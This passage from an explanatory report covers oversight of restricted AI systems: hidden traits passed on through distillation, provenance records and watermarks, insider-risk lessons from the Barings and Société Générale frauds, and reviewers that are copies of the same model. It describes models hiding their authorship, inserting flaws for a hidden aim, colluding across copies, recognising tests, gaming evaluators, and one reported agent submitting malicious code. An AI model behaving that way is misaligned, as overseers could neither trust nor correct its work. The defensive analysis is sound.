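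A student model unrelated to its teacher can still learn from the meaning of the teacher's text. If the teacher's essays consistently favour one political party, a student of any design can learn to favour it too. Developers would need to filter the text for meaning as well as use an unrelated student.

They can also test the student after training, which is easy if they know what to look for. At the rates in the owl experiment, about 15 answers from each student would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between them. Testing for a trait nobody has thought of is much harder. Even a tester who asks the right question could miss the trait if the standing instructions differ from those used in training, as the wolf results show.

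Egan and colleagues propose a way to search for an unknown trait. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, train a separate student on each, and record how each student's weights change. The students should learn different skills because their tasks differ, but a trait that the teacher leaves in everything it writes should change every student in much the same way. They therefore prioritize changes that are consistent across the students, even small ones.

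Suppose a skill changes the weights in one direction by 5 units on average, with a variance of 4 between students, while a trait changes them in another direction by 1 unit, with a variance of 0.01. If the two changes vary independently, the method divides each average by its variance, so the skill scores 1.25 and the trait scores 100. Researchers can then exaggerate the high-scoring change in a student and observe the effect. In tests by Egan and colleagues, students altered this way began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers on other subjects. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance.

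These tests used animal preferences in one small Qwen model, so they don't show that the method would find a subtle hidden goal. The method always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists, and people have to interpret the result. It would also miss a trait that varied a lot between datasets or that the tasks required. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that varies this much is less dangerous because student models won't inherit it reliably. Their argument is less reassuring for a trait that could do its harm in a single deployment than for one that matters only if it appears everywhere.

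Under a stricter response, the owner of an isolated system could forbid using its outputs to train any model that will have more access to the world than the system has. This would keep inherited traits out of models with greater access. It would also prevent some of the most profitable uses of the data, including training the small maths model for sale.

### The dispute over distillation

A model's owner can set rules for its own staff, but paying customers can also collect the model's answers and train other models on them. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces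 of words) from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, copying abilities that included software engineering, mathematics and legal work.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale of the copying and to the use of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and terms of use. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quote a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The article adds that the agencies published no evidence.

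This dispute is about who may copy a model's abilities. Neither government suggests that an American model tried to gain influence over the Chinese models trained on its answers, and there is no evidence that one did. Subliminal learning is also unlikely to have much effect if the Chinese companies build on their own starting models, since hidden traits mostly pass between models with a common origin.

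The figures show how much demand there is for training data from advanced models. They also show that a developer may not know which other models are trained on its models' outputs.

The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. People would then be using the difference between what a text appears to contain and what a model learns from it. According to the advisory, Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. If a company mistook an ordinary customer for a distiller, it would send altered answers to someone who has no reason to check them and might act on them.

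## Marking and tracing what AI systems produce

A company may learn that an AI model was faulty only after using the model's work in its products, reports and other models. It then has to find that work and decide what to withdraw. To find it, the company needs provenance, a record of which system produced each artefact, from what inputs, and who approved and changed it. Drug makers similarly use batch numbers so that they can recall one contaminated batch instead of every box on sale.

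An isolated system's outputs are easy to record at first because they all leave by one route. The owner can save a copy of each output with the date, the request and the model version. Tracing an output gets harder once people edit it, combine it with other work and pass it on.

### Recalling code from one faulty model

Suppose a software company uses version 4 of an isolated model for six months, and version 4 writes 590 of the 10,000 changes made to the company's five products in that time. A researcher then finds that version 4 often leaves out the check on who owns a private record, the same flaw that exposed users' secrets in many AI-written web apps.

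If the company kept good records, it can search in four steps:

1. Labels in the history of the code identify the 590 changes that version 4 wrote.
2. A comparison with the current code shows that programmers have since deleted 230 of them, which leaves 360 to review and repair.
3. Build records show which releases contain any of the 590, including old releases that customers still run. All of these releases belong to three of the five products.
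4. One of the three is a library that other companies use. When the company publishes a warning, those companies can look for the library in their own component lists.

One person spending half an hour on each change could review the 360 changes in about five weeks, and the two unaffected products could stay on sale.

Without records, any of the 10,000 changes could be version 4's work, and reviewing them all would take one person more than two and a half years. The company might try software that guesses which changes an AI wrote. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested this on 7.8 million commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. They removed every label naming an AI agent and trained detectors to tell the agents' commits from human ones. The best detector scored an agent's commit above a human's 86 per cent of the time. But agents had written only 5.9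 per cent of the recent commits, so even a modest rate of false alarms meant that at best a third of the flagged commits were really an agent's.

If the company used a detector with that precision to find half of version 4's changes, the detector would flag about 890 changes, 295 of them correctly, and miss another 295. It also couldn't distinguish version 4 from any other model. Much of the signal came from commit messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typically wrote 73 words where people wrote 10, but anyone can shorten a message.

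Even perfect records would miss some of the damage. A programmer or another AI agent may have copied version 4's patterns into new code, and a model trained on version 4's output may have learned them, but neither the new code nor the model would carry version 4's label.

### Build records, component lists and commit labels

The build records in the example could follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google introduced in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains. Its central document, called an attestation, links a finished program to the source code and process that produced it. The attestation identifies the program by its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. At the first build level, the attestation only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it, and at the third, the service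 also keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps.

SLSA is a response to attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020. Intruders had altered a program while the company was building it, so the source code looked clean and customers installed a backdoor that carried the company's genuine signature. An attestation makes such tampering much harder, but it doesn't protect against a weakness that an AI model wrote into the source code, because the program would still come from that source. Every record of origin has this limit, since it can be accurate even when the code is insecure, the photograph is misleading or the advice is wrong.

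A component list, or software bill of materials, names the packages in a product and their versions. Such lists became popular after December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j and many organisations struggled to find out which of their systems used the library. A component list doesn't show which functions inside a package came from an AI model, so a recall of AI-written code also needs labels on individual commits.

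Many coding agents add such a label automatically, for example a line crediting Claude as co-author, but users can often switch it off. Agents also leave different kinds of traces, so a search for only one kind can miss most of the work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 commits by Claude Code across a huge collection of public projects. Only 3.3 per cent came from the agent's own account, and most of the rest were identifiable only by text in the commit message. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that toolmakers should record authorship when an agent makes the commit, since nobody can recover a missing label afterwards. The tool around the model should write the label, because a model could omit it to hide its work.

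### The Linux kernel drops its label

The project behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adopted a label for AI-assisted code in 2026 and abandoned it within months. Contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" line with the name of the AI tool and the exact model version. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a change that replaced both with the word "LLM". Christian Brauner, who wrote the change, argued that product names gave companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information". The model version may add little for someone reviewing a patch, but it is the most useful part of the label in a recall, because "LLM" covers every language model that anyone used.

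In October, the Linux kernel's annual Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the label for AI-assisted changes. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle carried it, or about 10 per cent. One maintainer guessed that some 90 per cent of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others left the label off because they feared a backlash. If 90 per cent of changes had help from AI and 10 per cent carried the label, then 89 per cent of the unlabelled changes had help too, so a missing label was almost no evidence that a change was made without AI.

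Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, supported the decision. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports his view that developers should understand the code they submit, whatever tools they use. In July, Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, wanted to keep the label so that he would know to evaluate labelled patches differently, but by October he favoured removing it.

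*AI Coding Assistants*, the current policy in the Linux kernel documentation, still requires a human to review all AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. Maintainers also want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they now suggest explaining this in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. The information may then survive in an email archive but not in the code's history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects that when terrible defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them.

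The objection is fair, but a label on only a tenth of the changes would not have helped much with a recall. The kernel project is putting more effort into checking the code itself. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review system that runs several frontier models on each patch to weed out false findings. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes before release, but it won't help anyone find a particular model's work later.

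### How much code AI writes

Because so many labels are missing, researchers have to estimate how much code AI writes. The best published estimate based on the code itself comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise AI-generated Python functions, then applied it to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, from the Complexity Science Hub, dates this figure to the end of 2024, before most of today's coding agents existed.

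A classifier can accurately estimate the share of functions that AI wrote even if it often misjudges individual ones. Suppose it correctly flags 80 per cent of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of human-written ones. If it flags 30 per cent of all functions, the true AI share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 29 per cent. This estimate is right even though people wrote nearly a quarter of the flagged functions. The method works only while the error rates stay the same, and they may change with each new generation of models.

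More recent counts rely on labels and other traces. Horikawa and colleagues' figure of 5.9 per cent covers 1,226 established open-source projects from June 2025 to August 2026. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29 per cent of 128,018 projects by February 2026, but it counts a project even if an agent wrote only a small part of it. Both counts leave out code that somebody pasted in from a chatbot without disclosing it, so neither contradicts the earlier figure of 29 per cent. The true share in late 2026 is probably well above 29 per cent, but nobody has measured it reliably.

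### Signed metadata and watermarks

Images, recordings and articles travel further than code and are passed along by people with no interest in keeping records. The two main ways to mark them are to attach a signed record to the file and to hide a pattern in the content.

The leading standard for signed records comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. When a camera, editing program or image generator saves a file, it can attach a manifest that records how the file was made and includes a hash of the content. The tool signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the hash, which won't match if someone has altered the content without recording the edit. The manifest is hard to forge but easy to remove. Some websites strip it out when they process an upload, and the file then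 looks the same as one that never had a manifest.

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, puts a statistical watermark in the content itself. In images, it changes pixels too slightly for people to see. In text, it influences the choice of words. A language model normally picks each word at random from several likely ones. In a simplified version of SynthID's method, the model picks two candidates, and a secret key combined with the preceding words determines a score of 0 or 1 for each. The model uses the candidate with the higher score, or either one if they tie.

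Anyone with the key can score a text later. In ordinary writing, about half the words score 1. If the two candidates are different words half the time, that share rises to 62.5 per cent in watermarked text. A 200-word answer would then have about 125 such words instead of 100, and ordinary text of that length would reach 125 by chance less than once in 3,000 attempts. If someone paraphrases the answer so that only a quarter of the words keep their original context, the expected number falls to about 106, which ordinary text would reach about one time in five.

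The watermark also depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. When the next word is nearly certain, as in a short factual answer or much code, the two candidate words are usually the same, which leaves little room for a mark.

| What someone does | Signed metadata | Image watermark | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | Survives if someone copies out the words |
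| Retypes the text exactly | Lost | Does not apply | Survives |
| Paraphrases the text | Lost | Does not apply | Mostly lost |

A recall also requires the mark to identify the model version. A manifest can include the version, but a watermark can identify it only if the developer uses a different key for each version or hides a longer message in the content.

### Marking duties in Europe and China

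Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed an amendment that gave providers of systems on the market before August until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

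A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet the marking duty. Its drafts asked providers to combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is reliable enough. The drafts also asked them to give people a way to check content for these marks.

Organisations that use AI systems, too, must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An isolated system's report could therefore reach the public without a visible label because an editor had approved it, even if the editor missed a slant in the argument. Providers don't have to mark output if the system only helps with standard editing.

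China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a label that people can see or hear on many kinds of AI-generated content, and a hidden one in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. Online platforms must check what users upload and label a file as AI-generated if they find the hidden label, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and suspected AI-generated if they find other traces. Users can ask a provider for content without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record of this for at least six months.

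The Chinese content number is more useful for a recall than a mark that shows only that AI was involved, because the number could lead back to one particular output. But it is stored in the metadata, so a screenshot won't include it. Investigators may also need records for much longer than six months.

### AI songs on Deezer

Platforms can use marks to limit how far content spreads, as well as to inform people. The music streaming service Deezer runs its own detector on uploads, labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Deezer (2025) counted just over 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025. By April 2026 the service was receiving nearly 75,000 a day, about 44 per cent of all uploads. Deezer's October 2026 announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, put the number at nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.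 AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

When Deezer introduced its labels in June 2025, it put AI-generated music's share of streams at about 0.5 per cent. The share was already small before listeners saw any labels, so its size is not evidence that the labels work. Comparing uploads with streams is also misleading, because most listening goes to older songs, and most new tracks by human musicians get few plays as well.

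Many plays of AI tracks don't come from listeners. Deezer (2026) reports that in 2025 up to 85 per cent of streams on AI tracks were fraudulent, and that it excluded those streams from royalty payments. Fraudsters typically use automated accounts, which play a song whether or not it has a label. If AI tracks receive 2 per cent of all streams and 85 per cent of those are fraudulent, real people playing AI tracks account for 0.3 per cent of all streams.

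Excluding AI songs from recommendations probably matters more than labelling them, since many people find unfamiliar music through recommendations. Listeners might well play AI songs that reached them. In a Deezer survey, 97 per cent of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music in a blind test. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) notes that AI bands have attracted millions of streams on Spotify with no disclosure that they are AI. Labels also made little difference in the e-book experiment.

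None of this shows how much exclusion from recommendations affects listening. To measure that, Deezer could return a random sample of AI tracks to its recommendations, hide the labels on another random sample, and compare how often people played each. The published share may also be too low. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the detector recognises only songs from certain tools. A song from any other tool would count as human-made, carry no label and be eligible for recommendation.

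### Advice in a person's own words

A manager asks an isolated system whether to close a factory, reads its answer and explains the case for closure to the board in her own words. The board receives no file from the system, so it has no manifest to check, and her paraphrase has removed any watermark. Even a perfect detector would find nothing because the wording is hers, and the board hears the case as her opinion.

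The company can still keep records when people consult the system and when they submit proposals. A log of the system's answers would show that the manager had asked about the factory, and the board could require proposals to state which AI systems their authors had consulted. If the model later turned out to favour closures, the company could list everyone who had asked it a similar question and ask them what they did with the answers. Some would have forgotten, and experience with the kernel suggests that others would never have mentioned the system in their proposals.

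By the time someone finds the decision, it may also be too late to reverse it. The software company can replace version 4's code with a corrected release, but the manager's company can't easily reopen a factory after selling the machines and dismissing the staff.

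## Treating an AI system like a trusted employee

A record of origin helps a company repair damage after someone discovers it. Employers also have to limit undiscovered damage, because some employees do work their managers can't fully check. Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access misuses it. An isolated AI system whose work people trust poses a similar risk, because it doesn't need to break in anywhere if a company has already decided to use its output.

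The bank traders Nick Leeson and Jérôme Kerviel are among the best-documented insiders. Both had permission to trade and hid bets far larger than that permission covered. Britain's Board of Banking Supervision published its official inquiry into Leeson, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank*, in July 1995. Kerviel's employer published its own inspectors' findings in 2008.

### Nick Leeson at Barings

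Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. Barings allowed him to carry out clients' orders and profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Japanese exchanges. He was supposed to buy a contract on one exchange and sell a matching one on the other. The two would offset each other, so a fall in the market should have cost the bank very little.

Almost from the start, he also made one-sided bets. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the inquiry, describes how he hid them in an account numbered 88888, which he had removed from the daily reports to London. He traded between this account and the official ones, then told staff to change the recorded prices so the official accounts showed a profit and 88888 took the loss. On 20 January 1995, raising the average price of 6,984 contracts from 18,950 to 19,019 created 240 million yen of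 false profit.

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million loss |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million loss |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million loss |

Leeson could alter the records because he also supervised the back office, which confirms trades, makes payments and checks that the accounts agree. In August 1994, internal auditors called this "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he give up four duties, including signing cheques and checking the bank accounts. A regional manager told them Leeson would stop immediately, but Leeson kept all four duties.

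Barings also paid for his losses without knowing it. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that London had sent money to Singapore without independently checking the requests (Hansard, 1995). Managers thought they were lending more than £300 million to clients, but never asked why those clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, the Singapore exchange mentioned account 88888 in letters to the bank, but managers didn't follow this up properly. When an auditor found a discrepancy in January 1995, Leeson invented a deal with an American firm to explain it.

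Barings' managers valued Leeson for his reported profits, which should have made them suspicious because a strategy with almost no risk rarely earns so much. At one point they credited his trading with over 60 per cent of the revenue from Barings' worldwide derivatives business, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). About half of the company's profits went into a bonus pool, so the people who might have questioned Leeson also benefited from his results.

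Barings' hidden losses reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, and £927 million once its positions were closed. Its recorded capital was about £350 million. The bank might have survived if someone had found the losses two months earlier, when they stood at just over £200 million.

### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

Kerviel traded turbo warrants, which let customers bet on prices partly with borrowed money, and made offsetting trades to protect the French bank Société Générale from the risk. His desk had a risk limit of €125 million. By 18 January 2008, he had secretly bet €49 billion that share indices would rise, almost 400 times the limit. According to the bank's inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale lost €6.4 billion closing the position. He had also hidden a profit of €1.5 billion from 2007, which reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

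The limit didn't stop Kerviel because it applied to the desk's net position, and he entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out his real ones. The inspectors found 947 of these fictitious trades. He often chose types of trade that the bank would not confirm with the other party for some time, then cancelled them before it did.

Unlike Leeson, Kerviel did not run the back office. A separate division recorded his trades and carried out the first checks on them. But an assistant from that division entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades, and once answered a query about a discrepancy by repeating Kerviel's explanation. The inspectors suspected collusion and left it to the courts to decide.

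They also counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's activities and linked 39 of them directly to the fraud. Control staff mostly followed their procedures, which usually meant asking Kerviel for an explanation. One employee later admitted that she hadn't understood his answer. He supported some answers with forged emails. In November 2007, the Eurex exchange asked about his trading, including the purchase of contracts worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours, and his manager did not react.

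Kerviel's declared earnings rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, 59 per cent of his desk's total. He attributed €25 million of this to trading with the bank's own money, but the inspectors calculated that his authorised strategy had earned only about €3 million. None of his superiors examined the figures closely. His manager told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that Kerviel asked for a bonus of €600,000 for 2007, ten times the previous year's, and got half.

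The fraud came to light when staff calculating the bank's capital requirements noticed eight enormous trades. Kerviel gave them several explanations and changed the name of the firm on the other side. Someone then contacted that firm and learned that the trades did not exist.

This is the bank's account, and the bank had an interest in blaming one trader. Mediapart reports that Kerviel said his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied. The 74 alerts also look clearer in hindsight than they would have at the time. Market-risk staff attributed many of them to recurring problems with recording trades, so honest traders were probably setting off similar ones.

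### Separating work from approval

Separation of duties means that no single person or system may both carry out and approve a consequential action. The Barings inquiry called it fundamental to any effective system of control, and the insider-threat guide from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division recommends it too.

The rule applies to an isolated AI system with little change. The system can't release software, but a busy manager might ask it to write a program and its tests, then summarise the results for the person who approves the release. That person would be relying entirely on what the system wrote, much as Barings' managers in London relied on Leeson's reports. To separate the duties properly, the company would have someone other than the system choose the tests, run them and report the results.

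Independent reconciliation, which compares one party's account with records that party did not write, also works well for AI systems. It exposed Kerviel as soon as somebody contacted the other firm. A company can check an AI system's sales forecasts against till records, or test the actual machine when the system claims to have fixed a fault. This works only if an outside record exists, and one seldom does for a one-off decision such as closing a factory.

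When the two accounts disagree, the reviewer shouldn't resolve the disagreement just by asking the system to explain it. Société Générale made that mistake repeatedly, and it would be easier to make with a language model, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything. The explanation may still be useful as a lead, as long as the reviewer checks it against something the system didn't write.

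### A second copy as the reviewer

Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before an action goes ahead. If an AI system does the first person's job, the cheapest second reviewer is another copy of the same model, but that copy is likely to miss many of the mistakes the first one makes.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains how to measure this problem for models that build, defend and test software. Suppose b is the chance that the builder leaves a flaw in a given task, and t is the chance that the reviewer misses it. Across all tasks, the share of programs with a flaw that gets past both is

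E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the reviewer does worst on the same tasks as the builder. Multiplying the two average failure rates, as people often do, leaves out the second term.

For example, suppose half of a company's tasks are routine and half are hard. The builder leaves a flaw in 2 per cent of the routine programs and 18 per cent of the hard ones, or 10 per cent overall. Two possible reviewers each miss 30 per cent of flaws on average, but they struggle with different tasks:

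| Reviewer | Misses on routine tasks | Misses on hard tasks | Flawed programs approved per 1,000 written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles where the builder does | 10% | 50% | 46 |
| Struggles where the builder does well | 50% | 10% | 14 |

If the failures were independent, the reviewer would approve 30 flawed programs. A company that looked only at average skill would consider these two reviewers equally good, although one lets through more than three times as many flaws.

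Ghanem proposes testing a reviewer on two sets of known flaws, one from the builder and one from other sources. The coincident-failure ratio is the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's flaws divided by its miss rate on the others. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the reviewer is worse at catching this builder's flaws than flaws from other sources. In the example, the first reviewer's ratio is about 1.5 and the second's is about 0.5. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each kind of flaw, and again whenever either model changes.

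The paper reports no new experiment, and nobody has measured this across all three roles. But related studies that Ghanem cites suggest the same conclusion. In one, Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from five models by majority vote and got less than half the improvement in reliability that would have been possible if the models had failed independently. In another, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which agrees with the earlier finding from trading models.

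As with the trading models, buying the reviewer from a different company may not be enough, because developers train on much of the same public code and may build on the same starting model. Ghanem expects more independence from tools that work differently, such as proof checkers and programs that test software on many unusual inputs, although each covers only certain kinds of flaw. None of these tools can check whether the customer asked for the right thing, so a person still has to be responsible for the specification.

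The ratio is less informative if a model introduces flaws on purpose. A reviewer with the same hidden aim as the builder could catch every flaw in the test set and still approve flaws the builder introduced to serve that aim. Two dishonest employees have to find each other before they can collude, and either might report the other, whereas two copies of a model might not need to communicate, because the same training could lead both to treat a flaw the same way.

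Even a human reviewer can pick up the model's blind spots by reading its verdict first, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the model's. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that an agent with open internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project during a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, and that the human maintainer refused the code after a bystander publicly warned about it.

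People can't carefully review thousands of outputs a day. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, carefully auditing a sample would catch more mistakes than hurriedly approving every item. Sampling makes sense if the company can undo the mistakes it finds later. Before an irreversible step, such as selling a factory's machines, a second person should examine the individual case.

### Limits and reporting routes

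Companies could limit how much depends on one AI system, as brokers limit the size of trading orders. A lender might base no more than 5 per cent of its loan decisions on a model's recommendations until the first borrowers have had time to repay.

The two banks show how such limits can fail. Kerviel's false trades made his net position look smaller, so the lender should count every loan the model influenced, including any that seem to offset each other. It should take this count from its own records, not from the model. Both traders gained trust from profits that nobody had verified, and an AI system can gain trust in the same way from a good record that it helped to write. The lender should therefore raise the limit only after checking the results independently.

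Reporting routes matter because the first person to notice something wrong often can't act on it. At Société Générale, staff tended not to tell their superiors about anomalies, even very large ones, unless a procedure specifically required it. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* adds that a separate review by PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the control functions had too few resources for the amount of trading.

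An employee who gets a strange answer from an AI system needs someone to report it to, preferably someone who doesn't benefit from the system's success. A manager who has replaced a team with the system is a poor choice, for the same reason that Barings' bonus pool made it harder to question Leeson. Customers of the same model also need a way to combine their reports because, as with the hackable apps, none of them can see a pattern alone.

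### Leave, references and punishment

The US bank regulator FDIC recommends that bank employees take two consecutive weeks off each year as a safeguard against fraud, according to Ethical Systems' *Case Study*. While the employee is away, someone else does the job and may notice what is wrong. The safeguard works best against frauds that need constant attention. Kerviel had to keep cancelling fictitious trades and entering new ones, and he was reluctant to take holidays. One of his managers raised this four times and accepted his explanation that his father had died.

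A flaw in a program or a design needs no such attention. If an isolated system left a weakness in a company's software in March, switching the system off for two weeks in June would not expose the weakness. A break could still show whether staff can manage without the system.

The practice of checking references applies only partly to AI systems. A customer who gets good work from a model has tested the same model the next customer will use, whereas a person may change between jobs. But developers replace models often, and a good reference for one version is weaker evidence about the next. The tests of AI-written code also suggest that a model can serve one customer better than another.

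Of the safeguards against employee misconduct, deterrence applies least well to AI systems. A court in Singapore sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison, and the prospect of a similar sentence may restrain other traders, who have careers and freedom to lose. Nobody knows how to give an AI system a comparable reason to behave well. Developers can retrain a model after it misbehaves, but this changes the model, and it could teach the model to avoid only the misbehaviour that people detect.

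### Checks that people would not accept

Some of the strongest checks on an AI system would be impossible or unacceptable with a person. The owner of an isolated system can save every request and answer, because nothing leaves by another route. Société Générale archived emails and recorded telephone calls, but its inspectors could not question Kerviel's former manager, who had left the bank, and they had no record of what people said face to face.

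But a complete log is useful only if somebody examines it. Barings' London office received a file with information about account 88888 and never analysed it. A log of an AI system's answers also doesn't explain why the system gave them.

The owner can also easily have a model repeat a task under identical conditions, with no memory of earlier attempts. A bank couldn't have put Kerviel through the same unsupervised quarter 300 times in this way. If the model inserts a certain flaw in 1 per cent of programs, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. The owner can then repeat the series with a different customer's name, as Hirundo did with its web apps. These trials are less reliable if the model can recognise a test, and they may miss a flaw that it would insert only once, for one particular customer.

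A developer that hosts a model can withdraw every copy at once, whereas an employer who dismisses one employee can't remove everyone else who thinks the same way. Withdrawal prevents further flawed work, but it doesn't remove work that customers have already installed, and it can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves. All users also lose the system at the same time, so the developer may hesitate if hospitals or banks depend on it.

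### Whether the system needs a motive

The comparison with rogue traders may seem to assume too much. Leeson and Kerviel stood to gain bonuses and went to great lengths to avoid discovery. An AI system may not want anything. If so, it can't be disloyal, and treating it as a suspect could distract people from ordinary defects.

Most of these measures work regardless of motive, though. The Barings inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives, or even whether he had acted alone, but it could still recommend separating trading from the back office. Independent reconciliation would find a false figure whether someone had invented it or mistyped it. A limit on lending caps the loss from a careless model as well as from a deceptive one. Only deterrence requires a motive, and it transfers to AI systems less well than the other measures.

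An AI system's motive matters more after a check has found a flaw. If the flaw was an accident, the company can look for similar mistakes, but if the system produced it in pursuit of a hidden aim, the company has to suspect the rest of its work, including work that looks nothing like the flaw. After discovering Kerviel's fraud, Société Générale's inspectors searched its trading businesses in Europe, the Americas and Asia for his techniques and found no other cases. They were looking for known methods inside one bank, whereas the search for a widely used model's flaws would extend to every company that had bought its work.

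## Selling the work of a restricted model

A developer can limit what a strong model may produce, or who may use it, and still earn money from its work. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a model writes programs and an automatic evaluator keeps only those that score well on a test. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let only selected organisations use a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Neither system is isolated, but both need some check on the model's output before anyone uses it. The amount of checking that people have to do differs greatly between them.

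### Programs that compete for a score

To use AlphaEvolve, a customer describes a problem, writes a simple starting program and supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it a score. Google's Gemini models propose improvements, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle:

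1. The system picks programs from its collection and puts them in a prompt.
2. The language models write altered versions.
3. The system compiles the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. Correct programs that rank near the top join the collection, and the cycle starts again.

The system also keeps some programs that differ from the current best ones, for example in length or complexity, because a search that kept only the best could get stuck improving one mediocre idea.

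One of these programs helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor sits idle, and the program gives Borg a better rule for matching jobs to machines. The program recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). For a company that spent $10 billion a year on computing, that would be worth $70 million a year.

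AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's TPU chips and made an important part of Gemini's training 23 per cent faster. Google DeepMind said this speedup cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent.

### What the evaluator does not measure

An evaluator rewards whatever its code measures, which may not be what the customer wants. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in evaluators instead of real solutions. Suppose a mathematician needs a curve that never falls below zero, and the evaluator checks its height at 1,000 points. A curve that dips below zero only between those points would pass.

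Experts can close such loopholes, but this takes time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints they needed to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The automatic check therefore moves much of the human work to the start, when people decide what to measure.

Some properties of a program are hard to include in any score. A rule for assigning jobs might do well on last year's workloads but badly during an outage unlike any in the records. The score can also miss security flaws, as tests of AI-written code often do. Engineers can look for such problems because they can read the program. Google DeepMind counted this readability as an advantage of the Borg program.

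The check is much weaker if the same model writes both the programs and the evaluator. Separation of duties applies here too, so someone else should write the evaluator, or at least test it on programs with known faults.

### Programs that help train the next model

When AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training, its output helps build the models that may later propose programs for it. The reported gain so far is small. If each of ten successive models took 1 per cent less time to train than the last, the tenth would still need about 90 per cent of the original time.

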